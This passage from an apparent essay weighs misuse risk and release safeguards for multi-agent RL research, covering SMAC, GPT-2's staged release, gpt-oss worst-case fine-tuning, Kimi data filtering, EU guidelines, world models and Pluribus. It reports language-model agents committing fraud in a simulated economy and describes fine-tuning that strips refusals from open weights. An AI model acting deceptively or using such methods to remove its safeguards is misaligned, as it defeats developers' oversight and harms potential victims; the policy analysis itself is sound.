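Other papers in the sample gave better justifications of about the same length. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) uses repeated matrix games, in which players repeatedly choose from a small table of moves. Its justification names the simulation environments and learning algorithms in the release and concludes that they "pose no meaningful misuse risk". *Agentick* (2026) lists grid-world environments, recorded solutions and benchmark code. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists environments, training code and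 a record of the settings. Readers can check lists like these against the repository, which they can't do with a list of what the release doesn't contain.

*How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) explains that it releases an equation-based simulator but withholds the raw records of human interaction, so its explanation covers privacy as well as capability. *CoffeeBench* (2026) releases the code for a simulated economy and logs of the language-model agents that ran businesses in it. The logs contain dishonest schemes, which the paper describes as well known from human accounting fraud.

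This is the most explicit marginal-risk argument in the sample. It seems right for the logs, from which a would-be fraudster would learn little that isn't in a book on auditing. It is less conclusive for the simulation code, which someone could use to find out which model commits fraud most successfully, or to train one to do it better. As with the auctions, whether that would help with real fraud depends on how closely the simulated bookkeeping resembles real bookkeeping.

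### "Only a simulation"

Li, Pan and Zhang (2024) stated the argument from simulation plainly in *Kaleidoscope*, a year before most of the answers in the sample. They wrote that their experiments took place "in simulated game environments, thereby presenting minimal risk of misuse". (On societal impact, they answered N/A with almost exactly ICML's stock text.) The risk of misuse is surely minimal for two of their three benchmarks, MPE and SMACv2. The word "game" does not describe the third, Multi-Agent MuJoCo, very well, because its agents jointly control a simulated body with realistic physics.

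Training a policy in simulation doesn't by itself make it harmless, because researchers train almost every MARL policy in simulation, including those intended for real machines. A policy is harmless if nobody could supply its observations or carry out its actions outside the game, as with the StarCraft map 3m, or if it would run outside the game but do nothing of interest, as with the navigation task Spread.

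The claim that a release needs no safeguards is easy to check when a paper names its simulators. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), the trained policies "operate only within benchmark cooperative game simulators", namely a version of Spread and the cooking game Overcooked. "Only" is a little too strong for Spread, given what its agents observe, but the claim is still convincing. *Adaptive Context Length Optimization with Low-Frequency Truncation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, a set of grid worlds, and a football simulator. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers the training histories it releases, which come from grid worlds and procedurally generated environments.

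*Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) is less convincing. Its justification is that the data come from simulations and have "no known risk of misuse", and that the models are meant to run in simulated environments. But recipients can use a model for purposes other than the intended one. Reach-avoid learning trains an agent to reach a goal while avoiding danger, which is also useful for a real vehicle. The justification would be stronger if it explained why these particular models couldn't steer one.

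The argument needs even more support when the subject is closer to real attacks or real machines. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of human and AI defenders in a cyber-defence game, describes its attacker as "a small DQN on a synthetic graph". A DQN is a deep Q-network, the kind of agent that played Gathering. This short description is a good justification because it indicates the attacker's size and makes clear that it acts on an artificial graph instead of a real network.

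*Humanoid Horizon* (2026) is the paper that answers Yes. It refers to safeguards in an appendix and describes its released models, which control simulated humanoid robots, as simulation-only with limited potential for misuse. Five other papers in the sample gave the same reason for answering N/A. Yes is the more cautious answer, and it suits the subject because people often simulate humanoids in order to run the policies on physical robots later. "Simulation-only" may therefore describe the project's current stage rather than the limits of its policies.

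### Theory, effort and good intentions

Four papers answer N/A on the grounds that their work is theoretical. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) states that it poses no risk "by virtue of its theoretical nature", and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is "mainly about theoretical aspects, with no relation to such issues". N/A is correct for a study that releases only definitions and proofs, because there are no data or models to protect.

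The safeguards question is about released files, so describing a paper as "theoretical" doesn't answer it. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) evaluates its algorithms on synthetic benchmarks, and *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its own in simulated environments. Both mention this in their justifications, but the N/A is supported by their added statement that they release no high-risk models or datasets. Theory alone can also be harmful, for example in codebreaking.

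*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), which presents a method for automatically generating suitable training environments for an agent, gives an unusual reason for having no safeguards. It says the method is very specific to its field and "needs extra effort for misuse". This is more candid than most of the answers because it concedes that misuse is possible, and it resembles the direct-path test that NeurIPS applies to societal impact. But the paper doesn't indicate how much effort misuse would take. The extra effort would deter most people with a serious purpose only if it were large, such as building a new laboratory and collecting data for a year rather than programming for a weekend. The developer of a method should be able to make at least a rough estimate.

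*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the weakest argument in the sample: "Our paper focus on trustworthy MARL, so no possible risks." The conclusion doesn't follow, because robustness, a team's ability to keep working when something goes wrong, is as valuable to someone who runs a hostile swarm as to someone who runs a rescue team. Safety research often has this problem, since an effective way to find a system's weaknesses can help people exploit them as well as repair them. The paper's N/A may still be correct, but a focus on trustworthy MARL doesn't justify it.

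Four papers give no reason for answering N/A. *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* (2026) and *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) use the same sentence, "The paper poses no such risks", which is the checklist's own definition of N/A. *MALinZero* (2025) adds "We believe". In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), the justification is "[NA]". Few readers will miss an explanation in a paper on mathematical bounds in games, but they might in one on large competing teams, because the teams resemble drone swarms. A sentence about what the agents control would have addressed that concern.

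A few papers mention in support that their benchmark is public, but none relies mainly on that. *MASTARS* notes that its generated data are for the standard simulated benchmarks MPE, SMAC and SMACv2. This covers the benchmarks but not what the study adds to them, which in this case is also harmless. *MASTARS* trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, but its model produces sequences of observations for agents in games. An author who looked only at the technique might have worried about releasing a generative model, but what it generates is more important.

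### Military research with the same tools

A critic could accept everything so far about 3m and still object to SMAC, because the field's main product is knowledge of how to coordinate teams, and SMAC ranks algorithms by how often their teams win battles. On this view, the problem is that knowledge rather than the stolen checkpoint, and researchers who compete on SMAC are doing unpaid development work for armies, whatever they write on a checklist.

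Samvelyan and colleagues mention autonomous drones among the problems that make MARL important, and they acknowledge a grant from MURI, a programme through which the US Department of Defense funds university research. The grant suggests that someone in defence thought the subject worth funding, though it doesn't prove that the benchmark has been put to military use.

Other work has a military purpose from the start. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) simulates a team of guards intercepting "bandits" before they reach their targets. Its simulator uses the interface of PettingZoo, a library that *Adaptive Context Length Optimization* lists among its low-risk environments. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trains agents to decide which incoming drone to intercept first. Its settings include each drone's speed, size,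 target and explosive power. The simulator, training code and trained checkpoints are in a public repository.

StarCraft itself has been useful to military planners. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory used a language model to draft plans for a military operation and tested them in a version of StarCraft II adapted to represent that operation. The game already had terrain, different kinds of units and an opponent.

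These examples show that general tools and commercial games are useful for defence research, but they don't show that SMAC's release made much difference. The Army researchers needed the game, which anyone can install. The guards in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* get their tactics from differential game theory, an older branch of mathematics. PettingZoo only standardizes how they exchange observations and actions with the simulator. If PettingZoo hadn't existed, a competent programmer could have written a replacement fairly quickly.

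The examples are not clearly misuse, either. Shooting down attacking drones protects people, although the same simulator might help an attacker work out how many drones would overwhelm a defence. Researchers disagree about military work in general, and those who object to it can't prohibit military use of their code through an ordinary open-source release. SMAC's MIT licence, for example, lets people use the code for any purpose.

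### What withholding one more benchmark would change

The usual reply to the critic is that keeping one more benchmark private would achieve very little, and SMAC's history supports this. By 2024, GitHub users had forked the repository (copied it to their own accounts) 221 times, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Others have built alternatives. *SMAClite* (Michalski, 2023) presents a lightweight environment that does not need StarCraft II, which is awkward to install, needs a lot of computing power and is hard to modify.

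Gathering is an even better test because Leibo and colleagues, for whatever reason, did not release the code for it or their other social dilemma games, as Samvelyan and colleagues noted in 2019. Other researchers rebuilt the game anyway, though the missing code slowed them down somewhat and probably made early results harder to compare.

Withholding environments also makes algorithms harder to compare. Before SMAC, most papers on cooperative MARL used their own small test problems, which Samvelyan and colleagues said made real progress hard to measure. SMAC gave everyone the same battles. QMIX, the best of the algorithms tested, won more than 95% of battles on each of the five easy maps but no more than 3% on three of the hardest. Readers could not have seen that gap if each group had kept its environment private.

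Pointing to similar benchmarks is less helpful when defending the first environment of its kind. Samvelyan and colleagues could not have made that argument for SMAC in 2019, because it was the first standard test of decentralized control in StarCraft. They could have pointed out that software for connecting learning agents to both StarCraft games was already public, and that several groups had trained agents on small battles. But the better argument for releasing SMAC was that policies trained in it are useless outside the game, which would be true even if nobody had copied it.

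Neither argument addresses the critic's complaint about the direction of the field. Over the years, a benchmark that rewards damage will favour algorithms that are good at dealing it. The best time to act on that concern is when designing a benchmark. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted agents that coordinate with a limited view, and firefighting or warehouse work could have posed the same problem. Once hundreds of people have copied the battle scenarios, withholding another paper's code mainly makes that paper harder to check.

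## Why pretrained generative models are treated differently

The NeurIPS checklist gives pretrained language models and image generators as examples of releases with a high risk of misuse, and many MARL authors answer N/A mainly because they release neither. A pretrained generative model is trained on a large amount of general data to produce text, images, video or code. Five properties account for most of the difference between such a model and a StarCraft policy, which has only one of them.

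### What a StarCraft policy lacks

Pretrained generative models learn from such varied data that their developers can't list everything they have learned. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that text this varied contains natural demonstrations of many tasks, so a model that learns to continue it picks up some ability at each of them. By contrast, a policy for 3m, the StarCraft battle between two teams of three marines, learns only from that battle. Its developers may not foresee its tactics, but they know every action it could take.

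A language model also takes instructions in plain language, so someone who can't program can ask it for a phishing email. The 3m policy can only output one of its nine actions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) single out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives such a wide range of capabilities. When a developer publishes only a language model's weights, somebody else usually builds the interface. Adam King built one for GPT-2, TalktoTransformer.com, which appears in the timeline that OpenAI published in August 2019.

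A language model can do many tasks without further training. GPT-2 raised the record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 59% to 63% accuracy, although OpenAI had not trained it on that test's data. A stolen language model is therefore useful immediately, whereas a stolen policy trained on 3m, a StarCraft map with three marines, can't play a map with four.

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to one of OpenAI's models. An extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%, with little loss of general ability. This kind of fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining because the model already has the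 knowledge and the attacker only has to redirect it. A StarCraft policy has no refusals to remove and no general knowledge to redirect, so retraining it for a different task would probably be no faster than starting from scratch.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whether it is a pretrained generative model or a policy trained in a simulation. Constantin (2026) makes this point about open models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Irreversibility alone can't justify a safeguard, or every checkpoint on the internet would need one. It makes a bad release decision permanent, which matters a great deal for a model that can do thousands of things but very little for one that can only move marines in a game.

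### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. In February 2019 it therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training code and dataset. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many groups would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

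The releases ran as follows, according to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the released model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text, technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
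| August | 774 million | First version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between releases of GPT-2, four outside organizations studied the larger versions under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. OpenAI reported with the final release that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the largest model.

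The other findings were less reassuring. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognized text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI judged too low for the detector to be used alone. For example, if one post in a hundred is machine-written, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time in both directions will raise about five false alarms for every machine-written post it catches. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector also helped people who wanted to evade it.

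OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. Its staff watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and saw some people discussing how to misuse the model but nobody writing code to do it. Those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by the middle of May. This is decent evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about governments and organized criminals, who don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model.

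By November, keeping the largest model private would have achieved little. Larger language models had come out since August, and students at two universities had already replicated GPT-2. Those at one university decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, while those at the other published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But research done during those nine months informed the later steps.

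Staged release worked because each version was a weaker form of the next, so experience with a small model helped people understand a larger one. Researchers could publish a StarCraft benchmark's 3m scenario this month and a battle between 57 units the next, but they would learn nothing about misuse in between.

### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

Before OpenAI next released the weights of a language model, in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst outcome. Developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. So they modified the model themselves, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

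They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as that attacker, modifying gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant finds a hidden code by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. They did not release the resulting weights.

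The modified model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on all but one of the company's own benchmarks. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor, with web access. In cybersecurity the extra training made hardly any difference. No model completed any of the five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together, without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with hacking.

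OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the company's decision to release the weights: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High". On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore published the weights.

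The second question is about marginal risk, which the comparison, if anything, overstated for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those already were. The answer to the first question is less certain. They used simple tools and fairly small training sets, and acknowledged that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Their estimate also reflects the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available to attackers with the better methods of 2030.

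Simulation researchers can adapt this test more easily than the staged release. They would train the most harmful agent that an environment's rules allow and check whether it can do anything outside that environment. The answer is obvious for 3m without running the experiment, but less so for an environment whose actions are real commands.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model has roughly 100 million times as many weights as the 3m policy. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before release, so that an attacker would have to teach it the missing skills, not just remove its refusals.

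Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the company's announcement, traces this ability to security content in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot cut both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version that kept the security material, so this is one of the few cases where the effect of such a safeguard can be determined.

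On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the roughly 57 percentage points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3. Maier calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests, which is fair, because a model that solves four out of five such tasks is still a capable hacking tool.

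Moonshot's defence is mainly about marginal risk. It doesn't want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek already scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. These are serious arguments, but equal scores don't mean equal risk when one model is open and the other is closed. A closed model's owner can watch for attacks and ban accounts, and Moonshot can't do either for a downloaded copy.

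Filtering was less successful for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in the model's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no resulting drop in its biology scores compared with a similar model trained on the full amount. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI halved the material rather than removing it, and the subjects differ. Together they suggest that filtering a general model's data is a weak safeguard unless it is thorough, and perhaps even then. Related skills can come from material that nobody would think of removing, as when a model learns much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming material.

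Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API before publishing the weights. Outsiders can use such an interval for testing. The British and American government AI testing institutes jointly examined the previous model, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the open-weight release as upcoming. An author who hosts an environment for a few weeks before publishing its code would give reviewers the same opportunity.

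### How EU guidelines treat game-playing models

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and intrusion. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines turn this into an indicative test with two parts:

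1. The developer used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train the model.
2. The model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to play chess or video games using $10^{24}$ operations. This exceeds the computing threshold tenfold, but the model is out of scope because it can't generate any of the listed outputs. The Commission adds that the model's narrow range of tasks confirms this result. The same reasoning excludes a model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems.

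A StarCraft policy from an academic study would fail the first part as well. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each example. Suppose that the 3m network, with its 27,721 weights, trains on two million game steps for each of three marines, and uses every step 50 times:

$$6 \times 27{,}721 \times (2\times 10^{6}) \times 3 \times 50 \approx 5\times 10^{13}$$

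This estimate leaves out the rest of the training software and the game itself, but it is about two billion times below the threshold, so even a large error in the assumptions wouldn't push it over.

The Commission uses computing power as a convenient stand-in for generality, but allows exceptions. A speech transcription model can pass both parts of the test and still be out of scope because it does only one thing. Failing the test doesn't exclude a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a game-playing agent could qualify if it were truly general. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

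The guidelines support the distinction MARL authors draw between general-purpose and narrow models, but they don't show that a narrow model is safe. A model trained only to steer drones would fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model for the same reason a chess program would. Authors can cite the guidelines to show that their policy isn't a general-purpose model, but they still need to explain what it can do.

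### When the agents are language models

The contrast weakens when the agents in a multi-agent study are language models. The training loop is much like the one for Gathering, with text in place of pictures. The environment describes the situation in words, such as "two apples to the north and a rival to the east." The model writes a reply, and a short program converts it into a move.

The policy is now the language model's own probability of writing a particular reply. If the observation is $o$ and the reply $a$ consists of the words $w_1,\dots,w_K$, then

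$$\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(w_k\mid o,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In the simplest method, training nudges the weights after each reply:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$$

$A$ measures how much better the result was than expected, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Replies become more likely if they led to more apples than expected and less likely if they led to fewer. The agents can share one set of weights or each have their own copy. Developers already train general language models with single-agent reinforcement learning. For example, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes improving an earlier Moonshot model through interaction with real and synthetic environments.

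The game may be as harmless as before, but the checkpoint isn't comparable with a Gathering network's 34,000 parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that can already program, translate and persuade, and most of those abilities survive. Wallace and colleagues found that their additional training largely preserved gpt-oss's ability to reason. A language model trained to collect apples can still write a phishing email, so the fact that the agents only play a grid game doesn't limit what the released model can be used for.

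A checkpoint trained from a pretrained generative model doesn't always need restricted access. If the original model is already open, people can get its general abilities without the study, so researchers have to consider only what their training changed. It may have added a skill, which is trivial if the agents learned to collect apples but could matter if they practised bargaining, deception or collusion. It may also have weakened the model's refusals, which can happen by accident even when the training data is harmless. Researchers can check for this fairly easily by giving the model the same unsafe prompts before and after training. They can also publish only the changes to the weights, in a small file that works with the original model. This wouldn't stop an attacker, who can download both, but it would make clear what the study contributes.

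Researchers who fine-tune a closed model through its owner's API usually have no weights to release. They can still publish the environment, the prompts and the agents' conversations. If the agents imitate real people, the conversations raise privacy problems unrelated to the model's abilities.

A programmer could easily put 3m's observations into words, but a StarCraft battle would teach a language model little that is useful outside the game. Realistic hacking or fraud tasks are different because a recipient can use them to train a general model that already has most of the necessary background. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved gpt-oss. Security tasks were one of the two sources of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but Moonshot cut both sources together, so its figures don't show how much the tasks contributed. The gpt-oss result is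 also weak evidence about what the same puzzles would do for a current model, because gpt-oss was limited mainly by poor performance on long tasks, and models have become much better at those since 2025.

A fine-tuned language model is plainly one of the checklist's examples for the safeguards question. Answering N/A can still be defensible if the base model is open and the new training is harmless, but the justification has to mention both facts.

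### When the environment is a generative model

In SMAC and Gathering, programmers wrote the rules that determine what happens next. A learned world model replaces those rules with a neural network that predicts the next image from the previous ones and the player's action:

$$x_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_t,\;c)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $c$ is the user's description of the world. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 runs without a conventional game engine. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that if a player walks into a ball, the ball should roll away, although nobody has written a rule for balls. Such systems are called world models, a term David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized in 2018 with a model that learned from images.

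A world model of this kind has most of the properties that distinguish GPT-2 from a StarCraft policy. It learns from broad data, accepts prompts in plain language and generates new worlds without retraining. StarCraft's engine can show only StarCraft, whereas a user could prompt this model for a realistic street as easily as a cartoon forest, and perhaps for a violent scene or an imitation of a real place. The usual concerns about image and video generators therefore apply to the environment itself, even before anyone trains an agent in it.

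A separate concern is that researchers can train agents in a generated world by adding a reward. If the worlds are varied and realistic enough, the agents' skills may transfer to real machines better than skills learned in a single hand-written simulator. That would help people develop household robots, but also robots intended for harmful uses. However, the physics is only as accurate as the network's predictions, and an agent can learn to exploit a wrong prediction just as it can exploit a bug. Multi-agent research is further limited by the difficulty of accurately modeling interactions between several independent agents, which Google DeepMind listed as an unsolved problem when it introduced Genie 3.

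Google has widened access to Genie in steps and has hosted it at every step. In August 2025, Google DeepMind gave a small group of academics and creators an early look at Genie 3, explaining that open-ended, real-time generation posed new safety challenges and that it wanted feedback while it learned about the risks. In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that US subscribers to AI Ultra, a paid Google plan, could create and explore worlds in an experimental prototype. It also reported that the early testers had found entirely new ways to use the model. In November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the next version for eligible subscribers. Developers got it a day later, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026).

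This resembles GPT-2's staged release, except that Google gave more users access without releasing the weights, so it can still reverse its decision. Safety is probably not Google's only motive, since generating video in real time is expensive and subscriptions bring in money. One therefore can't tell from the terms of access how dangerous Google thinks the model is.

Experiments in a hosted environment are harder to repeat than experiments in a public one. Anyone can install the same version of SMAC and repeat an experiment from years ago. A study that trains agents in a hosted world model depends on a service that its owner can replace, as Google did when it moved Project Genie to a new model within ten months. Researchers can publish their prompts, the sequence of actions, recordings and the trained policy, but they can't share the environment itself. Google has already restricted access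 to it, so researchers don't have to decide whether to do that.

The Commission's guidelines provide a sensible way to separate these systems from more limited ones. A model that generates video from text meets the output criterion for general-purpose models, and would meet the compute criterion if its training was large enough. A small network trained on recordings of Gathering is also a "world model", but it can generate only that game's grid and apples.

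## Poker and Diplomacy agents whose code or weights were held back

People play poker online for money, so developers may have a good reason to withhold a program that can only play poker, even though it is as narrow as the chess programs that the European Commission leaves out of its definition of a general-purpose model. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) and Carnegie Mellon University faced this problem in 2019 with the poker agent Pluribus. Facebook faced it again in 2020 with ReBeL, another poker agent, and in a milder form in 2022 with Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy.

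The sim-to-real gap for poker agents is too small to offer much protection against misuse. An online poker site and a poker simulator both show a player two private cards, the shared cards and the bets so far, and both accept a fold, a call or a raise. A cheat would need software to read the screen and click the buttons, but the agent's skill would carry over intact.

### How Pluribus plays

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe as the most commonly played form of poker. Each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. "No-limit" means that players can bet everything they have in front of them. Two players must bet before they see their cards, and the larger of these forced bets, the big blind, is a unit for measuring winnings.

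Brown and Sandholm first computed a strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint. Pluribus played against copies of itself, starting at random and using no records of human play. The method is a form of counterfactual regret minimization. After each practice hand, the program goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each alternative would have won, which it can do because it has the strategies of all six copies. For each action $a$ in a given situation, it keeps a running total called the regret:

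$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(v_t(a)-v_t\bigr)$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is the expected result of choosing $a$ in practice round $t$, and $v_t$ is the expected result of the strategy the player was actually using. In its usual form, the method then chooses each action in proportion to its regret and drops any action whose regret is negative:

$$p_{T+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R_T(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(b),0)}$$

If the regrets are −20 for folding, 10 for calling and 30 for raising, the player stops folding, calls a quarter of the time and raises three quarters of the time. The player learns very little from the first rounds because everyone is playing at random, so early in training Pluribus multiplies the contribution of round $t$ by $t$. After 100 rounds, the first round makes up 1/5,050 of the total weight instead of 1/100.

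The full game has far too many situations for this, so Brown and Sandholm simplified it. They limited Pluribus to between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and grouped similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight. The resulting blueprint is detailed enough for the first round of betting. In later rounds, Pluribus searches for a better strategy during the hand.

The search extends only a few moves ahead, as in a chess program. A chess program can assign a fixed value to the position where its search ends, but this fails in poker because the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If the search is based on an opponent who always chooses each move a third of the time, playing rock every time scores as well as any other strategy, even though a real opponent would soon switch to paper.

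Pluribus avoids this by letting every player choose among four ways to continue after the search stops. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A predictable plan scores badly because an opponent can pick the continuation that exploits it. Pluribus also calculates how it would act with every hand it could hold before it acts on the real one, so that its bets don't give its cards away.

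### Ten thousand hands against professionals

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals drawn from a pool of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Brown and Sandholm adjusted the scores to remove much of the luck in the cards, and divided $50,000 among the professionals according to their results so that they would play seriously.

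Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind was $100, so this is $4.80 a hand, a very high rate against such opponents. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from just below zero to 97 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and got a p-value of 0.028.

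A second experiment also favoured Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Facebook AI (2019) later added a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this format. He lost 5 thousandths per hand with a standard error of 10, which is practically a draw. The two experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was better than most top professionals, and weaker evidence that it was better than all of them.

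Pluribus was also very cheap to train. It took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 of cloud computing. The team's earlier two-player agent, Libratus, had needed around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). During play, Pluribus used 28 cores and no graphics processors. Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse.

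If Brown and Sandholm had published the code and withheld only the blueprint, anyone could have computed a new one for $144. Withholding only the trained files may be enough for an agent that costs millions to train.

Facebook AI estimated that Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour if each chip had been worth a dollar. Few online tables have stakes that high. With a big blind of $1 and 180 hands an hour, Pluribus would make about $9 an hour from the same advantage, before the site's fee. That isn't much for one table, but an operator could run many copies, and most of the opponents would be weaker than Loeliger.

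### The reasons for keeping the code private

Brown and Sandholm explain in a note at the end of the paper that they withheld the code because people play poker commercially, and they judged that "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". They published pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the main algorithms that a programmer can turn into working software. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that releasing the code would probably have helped superhuman poker programs spread, which could have badly disrupted online poker. Brown told Business Insider that the possible effect on the poker community was part of the reason for withholding it.

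There was probably a commercial reason too. According to the paper's competing interests statement, both authors had a stake in two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot. The companies held exclusive licences to earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory, and that code made up most of Pluribus. An open release would have given competitors code that the companies had paid to license exclusively. The stated reason may still be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, and researchers without such a stake might have decided differently.

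Strategy Robot applies the laboratory's technology to defence and intelligence. Carnegie Mellon University announced that the poker-specific code it developed with Facebook would not be used in defence applications, but that the parties could use it for anything else. The restriction did not cover the general game-solving technology that Pluribus was built on.

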